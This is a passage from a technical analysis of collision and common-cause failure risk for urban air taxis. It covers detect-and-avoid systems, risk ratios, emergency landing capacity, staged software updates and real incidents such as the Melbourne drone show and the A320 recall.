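An air taxi that has left its plan, or that meets an aircraft whose operator filed no plan, has to find the other aircraft and steer clear of it. This is called detect and avoid, and it covers two tasks. Remaining well clear means making small corrections before any danger develops. Collision avoidance is a sharper maneuver in roughly the last minute before impact, and the standards let separate equipment handle it (Riedel, 2025, *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*).

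### Sensing and tracking

Cooperative sensors rely on equipment in the other aircraft. A transponder answers radio queries with the aircraft's identity and altitude, and the delay in the reply shows how far away the aircraft is. ADS-B, a newer system, broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position at least once a second. Non-cooperative sensors, such as radar, cameras and microphones, need nothing from the other aircraft. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) notes that most avoidance software requires sensors that are hard to fit on small drones, and describes a camera-based alternative.

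Every measurement contains errors. A transponder gives an accurate distance but an inaccurate direction, and it rounds the altitude. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how tracking software combines measurements over time, typically with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the aircraft's position from its last known position and speed, then estimates a position between the prediction and the new measurement, closer to whichever is more certain. The software also matches measurements to aircraft, either by identity code or by how close together the measurements are.

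Matching measurements to aircraft gets harder when more aircraft are nearby. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues maneuver instructions to pilots 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, according to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. Two of the example city's air taxis approaching head-on at a combined 80 m/s would be 1.2 km apart 15 seconds before impact. Each would have about 11 other air taxis within that horizontal distance.

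### Predicting a collision and choosing a maneuver

If two aircraft hold their course and speed, their relative position **r** and relative velocity **v** give the time until they are closest:

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

The distance between them at that moment is |**r** + **v**t|. TCAS can't measure direction well enough to use this formula, so it estimates the time to contact by dividing the current distance by the closing speed. This estimate works badly for slow approaches. Two air taxis 50 m apart and closing at 2 m/s are 25 seconds from contact, so a 15-second threshold would not trigger an alert, though a gust could push them together. Riedel explains that TCAS therefore also alerts the pilot when another aircraft enters a protected zone around the pilot's aircraft, however slowly it is closing.

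TCAS then compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, and then the gentlest maneuver in that direction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. Its many if-then rules interact, so a small change to them can affect safety in ways that are hard to predict.

The FAA has sponsored a successor, ACAS X, which looks up its maneuvers in a table that engineers compute in advance. ACAS Xa is for airliners, Xu for unmanned aircraft and sXu for small drones. Xr, for helicopters and air taxis, was still in development in 2022. The table gives each maneuver a value in each situation:

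Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the maneuver, and R is its immediate reward or penalty. T is the probability that the maneuver leads to situation s′. The sum is over all possible s′, the maximum is over the next maneuver a′, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards and penalties. The penalty is large for a near-collision and small for an alert or a change of direction. In flight, the software averages each maneuver's value over the situations consistent with its uncertain measurements, then picks the maneuver with the highest average.

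These tables are very large. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, built an experimental version that only changes speed. Its grid has about 16 billion combinations of distance, direction, speed and other variables for a single intruder, the term for the aircraft to be avoided. Adding a second intruder would multiply that number by about 40 million. Even with one intruder, the designers of ACAS Xu had to compute vertical and horizontal maneuvers separately. Tables built for pairs of aircraft can't fully plan for encounters with many aircraft at once.

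In the 2022 simulations, a system that only changed speed left 6 to 69 times as much risk as one that climbed, descended or turned. Operators of air taxis like speed changes because the vehicle stays on its approved route, but slowing down before a head-on collision only delays it. The simulated vehicles braked at 0.0625 g, a rate chosen partly for passenger comfort. At that rate, one of the city's air taxis would take 65 seconds to stop and would travel 1.3 km, about twice the average spacing between vehicles.

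### Coordinating with the other vehicle

If two vehicles on a collision course both climb, they can still collide. Airliners avoid this by coordinating their maneuvers over a radio link. Balachandran, Muñoz and Consiglio warn in *Implicitly Coordinated Detect and Avoid Capability for Safe Autonomous Operation* that small drones would need reliable links and a shared protocol to do the same, which could make them much more expensive. The alternative is implicit coordination, in which vehicles follow rules that produce compatible maneuvers without exchanging messages. The simplest rule is that both vehicles turn right when they meet head-on.

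Aircraft can choose compatible maneuvers and still block each other. Stroeve found that two remotely piloted aircraft that strictly follow ACAS Xu's guidance for staying well clear can end up in a livelock, in which they keep maneuvering but can't get past each other. In a busy city, two such vehicles would also obstruct other traffic.

Drones must also be able to detect each other. American rules generally bar them from broadcasting ADS-B, partly because so many drones could saturate its radio frequencies. Mosaic ATM's *Demonstration and Validation of RID DAA* instead used Remote ID, the identity and position signal that most American drones already have to send. A six-day flight test in Virginia showed that avoidance based on this signal is feasible.

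### Risk ratios

The usual measure of an avoidance system is its risk ratio, the probability of a collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Actual collisions are rare even in simulations, so researchers usually count near mid-air collisions, as NASA did in its Dallas simulation. They simulate each encounter twice, once with the system and once without.

For example, *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), a study by the FAA-funded university alliance ASSURE, used a set of 10,000 encounters that produced 2,709 near-collisions when nobody took action. A system that prevented 2,400 of these but caused 100 new ones would leave 409, for a risk ratio of 409/2,709, or about 0.15.

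| Encounter | Risk ratio | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS-type system, intruder has one too | 0.04 | International limit |
| TCAS-type system, intruder has none | 0.18 | International limit |
| Small drone, cooperative intruder | 0.18 | ASTM limit cited in 2022 |
| Small drone, non-cooperative crewed aircraft | 0.30 | ASTM limit from 2023 |
| Hovering rotorcraft that climbs or descends, intruder has no system | 0.028 | Result for an ACAS X logic |
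| Hovering rotorcraft that turns, intruder has no system | 0.172 | Result for an ACAS X logic |
| Hovering rotorcraft that changes speed, intruder has no system | 0.209 | Result for an experimental logic |

The last three rows come from the 2022 simulations by Katz and colleagues, so they suggest what ACAS X methods can achieve but are not certification results for any finished product. Climbing and descending worked best by far, but many small drones climb too slowly to rely on this alone and have to turn as well.

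The ASTM limit of 0.30 is stricter than what ordinary pilots achieve by looking out of the window. In flight tests for ASSURE and an earlier project, pilots saw the other crewed aircraft in only 186 of 431 encounters. ASSURE's simulations, based on those tests, gave a risk ratio of 0.78 when one Cessna pilot made a standard turn 12 seconds after spotting another Cessna, and 0.58 when both pilots were looking. The ratio fell to about 0.30 only when both pilots reacted within three to six seconds and either turned more sharply than standard or were unusually attentive.

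The ASTM limits don't cover traffic like the example city's. The current edition, ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), applies to drones up to 25 feet across that meet crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. It defines a measure for collisions between two drones but leaves the limits to future work. The city's air taxis are 39 feet across, and without intervention each would come within near-collision distance of another about 27 times an hour.

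Published risk ratios may also be too low. Designers have usually simulated encounters with perfect sensors and added altitude errors to the results afterward. But a wrong altitude can change the system's advice, so that a vehicle climbs when it should descend or gets no warning. Stroeve included sensor errors throughout the simulation and often found more near-collisions than the conventional method had estimated.

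Pilots' reactions mattered most in Stroeve's results, much more than whether an airliner had TCAS or ACAS Xa. Automatic maneuvers would remove the variation in pilots' reactions but not the sensor errors. Stroeve also notes that engineers developed ACAS Xu using models of encounters between crewed aircraft because they lacked data on unmanned aircraft.

### Multiplying the protections in the example city

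Without planning or avoidance, each of the city's air taxis would have 0.22 collisions an hour. Planning that prevents 99% of them leaves 2.2 × 10^-3. An avoidance system with a risk ratio of 0.05, close to the strictest international limit, leaves

0.22 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1.1 × 10^-4

That is about 1,100 times the limit of 10^-7. The city would have around 280 collisions a year instead of one every four years.

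The table adds further improvements one at a time, each row keeping those above it.

| Protection | Air taxis aloft | Collisions per vehicle per hour | Collisions in the city per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning that prevents 99% | 1,000 | 2.2 × 10^-3 | 5,600 |
| Avoidance with a risk ratio of 0.05 | 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 280 |
| A better risk ratio of 0.005 | 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 28 |
| Eight altitude layers, typical height error of 5 m | 1,000 | 4.5 × 10^-6 | 12 |
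| Half the traffic | 500 | 2.3 × 10^-6 | 3 |
| Better planning that prevents 99.9% | 500 | 2.3 × 10^-7 | 0.3 |

Even the figure in the last row is more than twice the limit of 10^-7 per vehicle per hour. The real figures would probably be higher, because one fault can make several protections fail at once.

Reducing traffic is effective, but the city would have to give up many flights. With planning at 99% and a risk ratio of 0.05, it could keep only about 30 air taxis aloft if it wanted no more than one collision every four years. Larger buffers between reserved volumes reduce traffic less. They help greatly where routes run side by side, but much less where routes meet at an angle.

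Fixed routes could prevent the most collisions if they cross at different heights, like roads at an overpass. In the earlier example, two routes cross and each carries one air taxi a minute. If each air taxi's height error is typically 5 m, raising one route 37.5 m above the other would cut collisions from 0.85 an hour to about one in 460 years, before counting any benefit from planning or avoidance.

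But if the air taxis on the two routes measure altitude from references that differ by 21 m, the same crossing would have about 109 collisions a year. An overpass also doesn't protect vehicles that merge on their way to a landing site. Fixed routes with a single altitude reference are still probably the best way to close most of the gap. The avoidance system would then deal mainly with merging traffic and vehicles that have left their routes.

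### Knock-on conflicts

An avoidance maneuver takes a vehicle off its planned path, where it may come into conflict with a third vehicle. If each maneuver causes k new conflicts on average, and vehicles resolve those in the same way, one original conflict leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The increase of about half that avoidance caused in Metropolis's Full Mix design corresponds to a k of one third.

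Suppose one vehicle in each conflict maneuvers and spends a minute off its plan. In the example city, a vehicle flying at random loses separation 27 times an hour, so each maneuver causes an average of 27/60, or 0.45, new conflicts. This average is k. When k is 0.45, each original conflict leads to a total of about 1.8 conflicts, including itself. With 2,000 air taxis aloft, k is 0.9 and the total rises to ten. At about 2,200, k reaches one and the chain of new conflicts no longer dies out.

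Altitude layers delay this considerably. With eight layers and a fifth of the air taxis climbing or descending, k is 0.2, and it wouldn't reach one until about 5,000 were in the air. Shorter maneuvers reduce k proportionally. But k doubles if both vehicles in a conflict leave their flight plans.

### The density at which throughput falls

Long before collisions become common, avoidance can slow traffic so much that fewer flights get through. Bulusu, Sengupta and colleagues, in *A Throughput-Based Capacity Metric for Low-Altitude Airspace*, simulated drones crossing a square 500 m wide at a normal speed of 15 m/s. All flew at one height and kept either 5 m or 10 m apart. The researchers raised the number entering per minute and counted how many came out, using three avoidance methods:

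| Method | Drones entering per minute at peak throughput | Added travel time near the peak | Beyond the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and hover | 60 to 80 | 1% | Losses of separation rise quickly |
| Choose the heading and speed with the fewest new conflicts | 60 to 80 | 0.8% | Losses of separation rise quickly |
| Steer as if other drones repel | 40 to 60 | 3% | Losses stay below four, but drones spill out of the square |

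With every method, throughput fell before safety did, so traffic managers could treat a drop in throughput as a warning and restrict departures. The hovering drones ended up very close together and barely moving, like cars in a traffic jam. Drones that repelled each other stayed apart by spreading into the surrounding airspace, which might not be available in a city.

A drone crosses the square in about half a minute, so 60 to 80 arrivals a minute put roughly 30 to 40 drones in it, or 120 to 160 per square kilometer. The example city has 2.5 air taxis per square kilometer, but its separation distance is 150 m. A fairer comparison is the average number of other vehicles that would be inside a vehicle's separation circle if none took avoiding action. In the simulation, throughput peaked when this average was about 0.01 for the 5 m distance and 0.04 for the 10 m distance. With eight layers,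 the city's average is 0.02, so the city may already be close to its peak throughput.

This is a rough guide because the simulation had no wind, obstacles or sensor errors. Planning would remove many of the city's conflicts before take-off, but an air taxi full of passengers cannot stop within about 23 m, as the simulated drones could. A collapse is also not inevitable, since Dutch simulations of airliners that kept themselves apart while following planned trajectories showed no sudden breakdown even at extremely high demand.

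### Learned avoidance policies

Reinforcement learning is one way around the limits of a table. A neural network trains in simulated traffic, where it is penalized for losing separation and gradually learns which actions prevent that. It can take several nearby vehicles into account at once, so in principle it can learn to avoid maneuvers that cause knock-on conflicts. The method that computes the tables in ACAS X is closely related to reinforcement learning.

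*Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) combines limits on how many air taxis enter the airspace with a learned policy meant to keep them 500 m apart in flight. The simulation does not include last-moment avoidance. To account for it, the study multiplies the remaining risk by 0.005. This ratio comes from earlier work in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision from 3.01 × 10^-3 to 1.50 × 10^-5.

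That multiplication probably overstates how well the avoidance system works. The encounters that a learned policy fails to resolve are likely to be the hard ones, with several vehicles close together or little room to turn. A system that resolves 99.5% of ordinary encounters may resolve a far smaller share of these. Limiting the number of vehicles is sensible for the same reason, because if a network was trained in moderate traffic, its training may not have included the densest cases.

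### Planning, avoidance and who must yield

There is still no agreement on how much a city should rely on planning and how much on avoidance in flight. Planning requires no extra sensors on the vehicle and prevents most conflicts before anyone has to maneuver, but it can't account for crewed aircraft that appear without a plan. Avoidance in flight can deal with those aircraft, but relying on it heavily causes further conflicts. In the example city, neither is enough on its own. Planning leaves 0.0022 collisions per vehicle per hour, and avoidance with a risk ratio of 0.05 leaves 0.011.

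The sharpest disagreement is over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to carry ADS-B, and that Congress has barred the FAA from requiring it on some military aircraft. Under current FAA rules, small drones must yield to all of these aircraft. The FAA's August 2025 proposal for Part 108 would partly reverse this. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones, except near airports and in the busiest airspace.

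Drone industry representatives told GAO that ADS-B works better than cameras, microphones or radar. Extra sensors also add weight, which can affect safety. By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and most relied on drones or their operators receiving ADS-B signals. Private pilots' groups argued that drones should carry a second kind of sensor, because an ADS-B receiver can't detect an aircraft that isn't transmitting.

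A second sensor can matter even if only a few aircraft don't broadcast. Suppose 10% of the crewed aircraft that a drone meets are silent in this way, and the drone achieves a risk ratio of 0.18 against the rest. If it takes no action to avoid the silent aircraft and their pilots don't see it, its overall risk ratio is 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.26. A second sensor that achieves 0.30 against the silent aircraft lowers this to 0.19.

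Requiring pilots to yield would help much less, because they rarely see drones in time. ASSURE flew a 60% scale model of a Piper Cub, far larger than most delivery drones, near pilots who didn't know the purpose of the test. The pilots spotted it in 22 of 50 encounters, and in half of those it was already within about 560 m. In the simulations, a Cessna pilot making a standard turn prevented 7% to 17% of near-collisions with the model aircraft, depending on reaction time.

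Drone operators have a reasonable case for requiring more crewed aircraft to broadcast their positions, since a transmitter would protect each aircraft from every drone with a receiver. Until more crewed aircraft broadcast, the duty to yield should stay with the drone, which can carry a sensor that scans continuously. The FAA eventually wants drones and other aircraft to exchange positions over a two-way link. GAO found that the FAA had set no clear technical milestones for this, and the FAA accepted GAO's recommendation to set some.

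## Failures that strike many vehicles at once

Most crashes counted so far in the example city have separate causes, but a storm, a satellite navigation failure or a faulty software update can affect hundreds of vehicles within minutes.

### One crash a year or 100 in a century

A fleet that averages one crash a year, each with its own cause, has the same average crash rate as a fleet that crashes only in a shared event that brings down 100 vehicles once a century on average. At 0.4 deaths on the ground per crash, both fleets have 0.4 expected deaths a year, which meets the city's limit of one.

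| | Separate crashes | Shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Average crashes per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without a crash | 37% | 99% |
| Standard deviation of yearly crashes | 1 | 10 |
| Crashes in the worst year of a typical century | 4 or 5 | 100 |
| Deaths on the ground in that year | About 2 | 40 |

If every event brings down m vehicles, the variance of the yearly number of crashes is m times the average. A limit on expected deaths does not account for this variance. Neither does a limit on individual risk, because each resident's yearly chance of being killed is the same under both fleets. With two passengers per air taxi, the shared event could also kill 200 people on board in a single day.

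A regulator can use a limit on societal risk to distinguish the fleets. Suppose the city allows one accident a year that kills at least one person. The British rule would then allow accidents that kill at least 40 once in 40 years, so the once-a-century event is acceptable. The stricter Dutch rule would allow them only once in 1,600 years, so the event is unacceptable. The regulator must count the 100 crashes as one accident, because counting them separately would make the curve look as harmless as the first fleet's.

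The city's air taxis would face such an event if about 20% of their 5.1 expected crashes a year came from shared causes that each hit 100 vehicles. This share is β in the beta-factor model.

### Losing several protections together

A shared cause can also disable several protections whose failure probabilities were multiplied together in the collision estimates. Without planning or avoidance, the city would have 110 collisions an hour, and its allowance is one every four years. If one failure disabled every protection and the air taxis kept flying, about 8 seconds of such flying per year would use up the allowance.

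In *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility*, Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues developed a way to include such failures. They simulated a 24 km by 16 km area south of Paris, with air taxis flying between suburbs, surveillance drones, and other drones passing through. Their model distinguishes local failures, such as a broken receiver, which affect one flight, from global failures, which affect every flight in the region. The four global failures are unforecast bad weather, loss of satellite navigation, reduced accuracy of satellite navigation, and loss of the ground network that carries pilots' commands.

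Global failures are so rare that a random simulation might never include one. So the team simulates each combination of working and failed systems separately, multiplies the risk in each by that combination's probability, and adds the results. There are four combinations for two systems and 16 for all four conditions.

In this model, one global failure can disable several functions. An aircraft without satellite navigation can't broadcast its position, so others can't avoid it. If the command network fails, remote pilots stop receiving avoidance alerts, and the aircraft don't act on the alerts by themselves.

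The published results cover avoidance and pilots' reactions but include no figure for how much global failures add. In one scenario, avoidance cut close encounters between air taxis from 0.022 to 0.0048 per flight hour. The remaining encounters all happened in the urban areas where the air taxis took off and landed, partly because the avoidance system was off during vertical flight.

The same method applies to the example city. The table is based on satellite navigation and the data link each failing for one hour a year. Planning still prevents 99% of collisions when only the link fails, but nothing prevents them when navigation fails.

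| Satellite navigation | Data link | Share of flight time | Collisions per vehicle per hour | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 99.96% | 10^-7 | 1.0 × 10^-7 |
| Working | Failed | 0.02% | 2.2 × 10^-3 | 4.3 × 10^-7 |
| Failed | Working | 0.02% | 0.22 | 4.3 × 10^-5 |
| Failed | Failed | 0.000004% | 0.22 | 8 × 10^-9 |

The total is about 440 times the limit of 10^-7, and nearly all of it comes from the hour without navigation. The last row also assumes the two failures are unrelated. A jammer or a power cut could cause both, which matters a lot if one system backs up the other.

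### Navigation, data links and traffic services

Low-altitude aircraft depend heavily on satellite navigation and radio links, both of which are vulnerable to interference and false signals (Ren, 2026, *Integrated Sensing and Communication for Low-Altitude Security*). A vehicle can detect that it has lost its position because of interference, but it may not detect spoofing, which replaces the real signal with a false one. If a false signal shifted every air taxi's calculated position by the same 50 m, the taxis would stay the same distance apart but might hit buildings. If it affected only some of them, they could also hit the others.

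A lost data link should matter less to an autonomous air taxi than to the remotely piloted aircraft in the Paris model. The air taxi can continue its flight if it can avoid traffic by itself and already has a landing site assigned. But if every vehicle follows the same fallback rule and turns back to where it started, together they create unplanned traffic.

If the traffic service fails, operators can stop all departures and let the air taxis already flying continue to their destinations. With ten-minute flights, all of them would land within ten minutes. The collision rate is proportional to the square of the traffic, so there would be a third as many collisions over those ten minutes as at full traffic. If planning had removed 99% of collisions beforehand, about one outage in 16 would lead to a collision, even without any avoidance in flight. Losing satellite navigation would lead to 100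 times as many collisions, or about six per outage.

### Drone shows in Melbourne, Orlando and Sydney

On July 14, 2023, 500 light-show drones took off beside Melbourne's Victoria Harbour, and 427 ended up in the water. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the manufacturer's wind limit was 8 m/s. The crew measured 7 m/s on the ground 13 minutes before launch, and the pilot knew it was probably windier higher up. The wind in the show area reached 18.5 m/s.

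Up to 397 drones were out of position at the same time. Some dropped from the upper layers of the formation and hit drones below. The control computer then lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds. The pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time in 32 earlier shows and training flights, but that night up to ten occurred at once.

The fallback also failed because of the wind. The pilot told the drones to hold their positions, but their motors couldn't do that and keep them in the air, so most sank into the harbor. Recalling the whole swarm would probably have caused more collisions, because the drones had no sensors for avoiding each other. The control software showed the wind speed throughout, but it had no alarm, and neither pilot knew about the display. The operator's wind plan allowed the crew to send up one drone first to measure the wind at show height,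 but they didn't do so.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes another show with 500 drones, in Orlando on December 21, 2024, where the shared cause was a mistake in preparation. The crew rebooted the whole fleet shortly before launch and never sent the file with the final flight paths. The show was also rotated 7 degrees out of position, enough to move a point 100 m from the center by 12 m. Drones collided, and one seriously injured a child.

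The rotation had brought the show's virtual fence too close to the audience, and the fence was set to 5 m instead of the company's standard 1 m. The same setup errors therefore disturbed the flight and weakened the protection around it. About 48 drones were affected. The pilot let the others finish the show, judging this safer than trying to pause it and bring them back.

DroneXL (2026) reported that 83 drones fell into the water and six onto a boardwalk in Sydney on May 25, 2026. Nobody was hurt. The operator told LBC (2026) that drones had made automatic emergency landings because of "compromised positional accuracy." The ATSB (2026) classed the accident as involving a data link but had not yet published its findings.

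Air taxis would not fail exactly as these drones did. The Melbourne drones weighed 725 g, flew as little as 1.5 m apart and were all in the same wind. The example city is 20 km across, so a gust front moving at 15 m/s would take 22 minutes to cross it, and vehicles on the far side could land before it arrived. Air taxis should also be able to avoid each other. But a wrong setting sent to a whole fleet, or a fallback that depends on whatever has failed, is just as dangerous for air taxis.

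### The Airbus A320 recall

In late 2025, a problem on one airliner led to a recall of about 6,000 aircraft. A JetBlue A320 was cruising on October 30 when its nose dropped for four or five seconds, probably during a switch between two flight-control computers, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries.

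Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers running the newest software. In the worst case, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose could move without a command and overload the structure, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). An emergency order in November required airlines to fix each aircraft before its next passenger flight. The newest software was meant to protect against loss of control, according to a trade-press report linked in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among system-safety specialists.

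Most aircraft only needed their previous software restored. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that this would take three hours of work per aircraft, costing $255. Airbus (2025) reported on December 1, three days after its first alert, that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix. About 1,000 of the oldest aircraft needed different hardware, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Two airlines canceled around 90 flights each. Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until December 8.

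The recall is encouraging for air taxis because the problem appeared on one aircraft before it affected many, and the old software was still available. About 40% of A320-family aircraft had other configurations and could keep flying. But the airlines made the change on the ground. A software fault triggered by a date or by a message sent to the whole fleet can appear in every air taxi at once during flight, with no earlier case as a warning.

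### Robotaxis that stopped together

Vehicles that run the same neural network make the same mistakes, but usually at different times. A new crane that the network can't recognize would endanger one air taxi after another, and operators could ground the fleet after the first accident. But snow, smoke or low sun can cause errors in all the vehicles within the same hour.

A blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, caused a problem for many of Waymo's robotaxis at once. The cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

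The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Some robotaxis blocked others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, argues that such jams are hard to clear if remote staff treat each car as independent.

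A few remote helpers are enough for a large fleet only while requests are spread out. If each of the example city's 1,000 air taxis needs a minute of help every ten hours, fewer than two helpers are busy on average. But if the city employs five helpers and all the air taxis ask at once, answering everyone will take 200 minutes, and only 100 air taxis will get help in the first 20.

On March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis in Wuhan stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction," according to AP. Caixin Global (2026) puts the local fleet at over 1,000. Some passengers were stranded on an expressway. One car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. There were minor collisions, but police reported no injuries.

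A car can stop and wait, even if it blocks the road, but an air taxi that stops has to hover, which drains its battery quickly. Its fallback must therefore end in a landing and work without a response from the ground.

### Landing 1,000 air taxis at once

With ten-minute flights, about 100 of the city's air taxis land every minute. If operators stop departures and all the usual landing places stay open, all of them are on the ground within ten minutes. The landing places fill up because vehicles that land can't leave again, so the city needs room to park 1,000 more air taxis than usual.

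A harder case is one in which vehicles can't reach their destinations, for example because strong wind has closed the rooftops. Let R be the battery reserve, d the time needed to raise the alarm and reach another landing place, and t the time each landing occupies that place. The city then needs about

1,000 × t ÷ (R − d)

landing places. With a 20-minute reserve, three minutes to raise the alarm and five minutes to get there, 12 minutes remain for landings.

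| Time left for landings | Places needed if each vehicle clears in 1 minute | Places needed if each clears in 3 minutes | Places needed if vehicles can't move off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 84 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 6 minutes | 167 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3 minutes | 334 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These totals assume that the places are distributed in the same way as the vehicles. If half the air taxis are over the central 40 km², half of the 250 places must be there too, or about three per square kilometer.

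Open ground could serve as landing space if the vehicles can't move after landing. If each air taxi needs a square 25 m on a side, 1,000 of them need 0.6 km², less than 0.2% of the city's area. Sports fields and parking lots could provide that much, but they often have people or cars on them.

If 1,000 air taxis each chose one of 1,000 emergency landing places at random, about 370 would arrive at a place that was already taken. Each flight plan should therefore reserve a place that the vehicle can reach without a data link. The reservation has to change along the route, since a place near the start may be out of reach by the end.

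A mass landing would probably be more dangerous per flight than normal traffic, because vehicles converge on unfamiliar places with little battery left. If 1% of the air taxis crashed, there would be ten crashes and about four deaths on the ground. The city could accept that once every four years only if no other crash killed anyone.

### Staged updates and mixed software

Operators can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few vehicles first. Suppose an update contains a defect that causes one crash per 1,000 flight hours. If all 1,000 air taxis received the update, it would cause about 14 crashes on the first day. If only ten received it, they should average one crash a week, and a month's trial would have a 98.5% chance of revealing the defect. Flying the trials without passengers, over empty land, would reduce the harm further.

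Staging an update does little against a fault with a rare trigger. If a certain kind of solar storm comes once every five years, a month's trial has less than a 2% chance of including one. Staging also prolongs the risk when the update fixes something dangerous. If the old software caused all 5.1 of the city's yearly crashes, waiting a month would lead to about 0.4 more.

Running different software on different vehicles makes shared failures smaller but more frequent. If a software fault is what brings down 100 vehicles once a century in the earlier example, that fleet could instead run four independent versions, each on a quarter of the vehicles and each as faulty as the original. A shared failure would then bring down 25 vehicles once every 25 years. The average would still be one crash a year, but the worst event would kill about 10 people on the ground instead of 40.

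That would still be too often under the Dutch rule, which, applied to the city, would allow an accident with 10 deaths only once in 100 years. To meet the rule by mixing software alone, the city would need 16 versions. The tests of redundant software also found that separately written programs share some mistakes. If a tenth of the faults hit every version, the city would still lose 100 vehicles at once about every 1,000 years.

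Each version needs its own testing and approval, and builds up flight experience more slowly. Different versions must also make compatible avoidance maneuvers, so two or three versions are probably the practical limit. An easier first step is to keep part of the fleet on the previous release for a while. The two releases share most of their code, so this protects mainly against new faults, but the A320 recall shows that such faults can affect thousands of aircraft.

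### Backup navigation and limits on traffic

If vehicles share a weakness in satellite navigation, backup navigation helps more than mixed software. An air taxi could use cameras, motion sensors or signals from mobile phone masts. Ren proposes that the masts also track aircraft by their radio reflections, so that a traffic service can compare where a vehicle is with where it reports being. This could expose spoofing, but buildings block the signals and small aircraft reflect them weakly.

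The backup has to keep working when satellite navigation fails. In the earlier example, navigation is out for one hour a year. If the backup is out for an unrelated hour each year, the outages will rarely overlap, and the city can expect one resulting collision about every 46 years. But if a tenth of the navigation outage also disables the backup, the air taxis lose both for six minutes a year and have about 11 collisions in that time. Motion sensors are a useful third source because they need no outside signal. Their position errors grow with time, but they can cover the few minutes it takes to land.

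Limiting the number of vehicles in the air helps against every shared cause of failure, including those nobody has thought of. With 500 air taxis aloft instead of 1,000, a navigation failure followed by an immediate landing would cause one or two collisions instead of six. The city would need half as many emergency landing places, but it would also have half as many flights.

A cap based on landing capacity would be easier to justify than a fixed one. If the city has 100 emergency landing places and each can take four vehicles in 12 minutes, the city should allow no more than 400 in the air at once. It could lower the cap further when forecasters expect strong wind or a solar storm, and raise it as operators add landing places. Some precautions cost almost nothing. The Melbourne operator, for example, now sends up one drone to measure the wind before it launches the rest.

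## Showing that the failure rate is low enough

The example city's limits are useful only if someone can show that its air taxis meet them. The most direct evidence is a long record of flying without a crash.

### The rule of three

If the true crash rate is λ per hour, the chance of flying T hours without a crash is e^(−λT), which falls to about 5% when λT reaches 3. A fleet with no crashes in T hours therefore has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/T per hour on its crash rate. At any higher rate, the fleet would have less than a 5% chance of flying that long without a crash.

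| Crash rate per flight hour | Hours without a crash | Time in the example city | Time with ten test vehicles flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 7 months | 34 years |
| 5 × 10^-7 | 6 million | 14 months | 68 years |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 5.9 years | 342 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 587 years | 34,000 years |

The second row is roughly the rate the city needs to keep deaths on the ground within its limit. The record still counts after a crash, but the city has to wait longer. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three, so a city with one crash would need about nine years to support a rate of 10^-7.

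A fleet that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true rate is exactly 10^-7, it has only a 5% chance of flying 30 million hours without a crash. For a 90% chance, its rate would have to be about 3.5 × 10^-9, or 1/28 of the limit. A fleet that far exceeds the limit is much easier to identify, because at a rate of 10^-6 the city's first crash would come after ten weeks on average.

The rule also treats every flight hour as a separate test. That is reasonable for failures like a worn bearing, but 1,000 air taxis running the same software in the same storm are closer to one test than to 1,000. For shared failures, the city should count years instead of flight hours. One year without a shared failure gives an upper bound of three a year. If each would bring down 100 air taxis, the city can't rule out 300 crashes a year. To show that shared failures happen less than once a century,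 the city would need 300 years without one, however many vehicles it flies.

Salako and Zhao (2022) studied a nuclear plant's protection system in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They found that assuming tests are independent can make the reliability assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure probability can still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests.

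### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

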